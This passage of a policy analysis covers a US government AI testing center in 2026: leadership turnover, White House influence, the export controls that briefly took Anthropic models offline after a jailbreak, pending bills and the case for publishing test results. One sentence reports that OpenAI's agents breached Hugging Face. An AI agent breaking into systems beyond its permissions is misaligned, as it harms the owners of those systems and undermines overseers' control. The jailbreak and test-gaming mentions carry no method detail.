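The center also lost two directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" when the center announced its new agreements in May, according to Axios. Fall left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter first says that he resigned, and later that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. The Associated Press also says he resigned, so only Burns's dismissal is well established. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, now also runs the center.

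Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the official reason for the plan to move three of the center's senior officials there was that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions about AI. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

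There is no public evidence that anyone has softened a finding to suit the industry, as critics fear. But Cairncross, one of the center's new supervisors, was among those who told it to stop publishing, which makes it less likely that an unwelcome result will become public. It is also reasonable to hope that the move will give the center more prominence, because it needed more influence inside the government that summer.

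### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after news of the halt, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), Anthropic could not bar only foreigners because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI had limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

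The UK institute already had its interim results on Fable 5's safeguards. According to Transformer, the US center also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities.

Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak apparently led to the controls. The company took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes him as trusted by the private sector. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described it as the outcome of a struggle between people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appeared to have less influence than the others. Bessent and Wiles later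 pressed his department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Transformer concluded that the center's tests had little influence. That conclusion relies on reporting about who took part in the discussions, so it could have missed a result that reached the decision-makers indirectly. The public evidence mostly supports it. Anthropic later reported that the center thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. If the center already thought so on 12 June, officials overruled or ignored it. If it came to that view later, its testing may have helped to end the restriction, though the pressure from Bessent and Wiles would also explain the reversal.

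It can be reasonable to act before testing is complete, because a dangerous jailbreak can spread in hours. But officials needed to test whether weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws. Anthropic later argued that they could. A government tester with access to several models could probably have checked this in a few days, and confirming it would have removed most of the case for an 18-day restriction.

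Even less is known about GPT-5.6. Transformer reported that the center was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved the model. The UK institute had found weaknesses in GPT-5.6, but the reporting does not connect them to the delay. The senators' account mentions discussions with the administration but no test.

The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but objected that outsiders could not tell what standard the administration had applied. They warned that customers who feared sudden shutdowns would choose Chinese models, and cited as evidence a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This evidence is weak because they did not name the company. If it was Z.ai, the release of GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension could explain much of the rise.

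Their questions were better than their evidence. They asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a weakness that a developer can fix, and an ability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked whether a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks. With an agreed answer to the first question, officials would have had to say which kind of problem Fable 5 had, which would have made test results much harder to ignore.

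### Bills to put the center on a legal footing

No law sets out what the center must do. The AI Security and Innovation Act would change that, and would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer gave a different reason, that a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million.

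At the autumn 2026 exchange rate, $20 million is about 25% of the UK institute's planned annual budget, and $100 million is about 125%. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money separately each year.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had earlier drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give the center a legal basis and also block some state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and would license private auditors of AI models. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. According to Transformer, the clause on state laws left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

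In July, the same two members and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which concerns developers more than the center. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the size of the developer. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, to add rules on containing models.

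None of these proposals appears to have reached a vote of the full House. By 5 November, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress was calling on the next Congress, in which Democrats take over the majority, to set safety standards (Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

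A legal basis would make it harder for a future administration to close the center, and could help it recruit, but it might not have changed what happened in June. Accounts of the AI Security and Innovation Act mention no requirement that officials consult the center before restricting a model, and no right for the center to publish over the White House's objection. Adding a short clause on each would probably increase the center's influence more than doubling its budget would.

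### What should stay secret?

Governments have three good reasons to withhold material from their tests, but each justifies withholding only some of it. One reason is that the material could help attackers, but this rarely justifies hiding a model's overall success rate on a network attack once the model is on sale. A capable attacker can find that rate by trying the model, while a hospital or a water company is unlikely to run such a test and has to rely on someone else's.

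Developers might train their models to pass, which is a reason to hide the test questions but doesn't justify hiding the scores. If the threshold is secret, developers don't know what the government considers dangerous and can't prepare suitable safeguards in advance.

Trade secrets matter most before a model is released. After release, the main worry is that the company will refuse to share its next model if testers embarrass it. The UK institute reportedly lost early access to an Anthropic model in the year the institute published most, though there is no public evidence that the two were connected.

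Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. The UK institute disclosed the router fault in Zero Energy, so readers could give the result less weight. If a classified benchmark had a similar fault, officials might restrict or approve a model based on a faulty score, and no outside expert could correct them. Other testers also need published results as a baseline for their own, which was Budd's main point.

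Secrecy about the rules does the most damage to trust, because suspicions about the administration's oversight of AI can't be disproved while the rules are unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act over the White House's unpublished testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

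Some of the secrecy would be easy to end. In her proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggested that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to the strongest models, since the order contains none. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests for hacking ability.

A sensible default would be to publish each model's scores, the test conditions and any known faults soon after release, and to withhold the questions and attack methods. The UK institute now comes close to this for the models it chooses to write about, but by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and published separate reports on only a few. If it mainly writes up the most striking results, readers will get an exaggerated idea of how fast models are improving. A public list of every model tested, and in which areas, would let readers see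 which results were unpublished.
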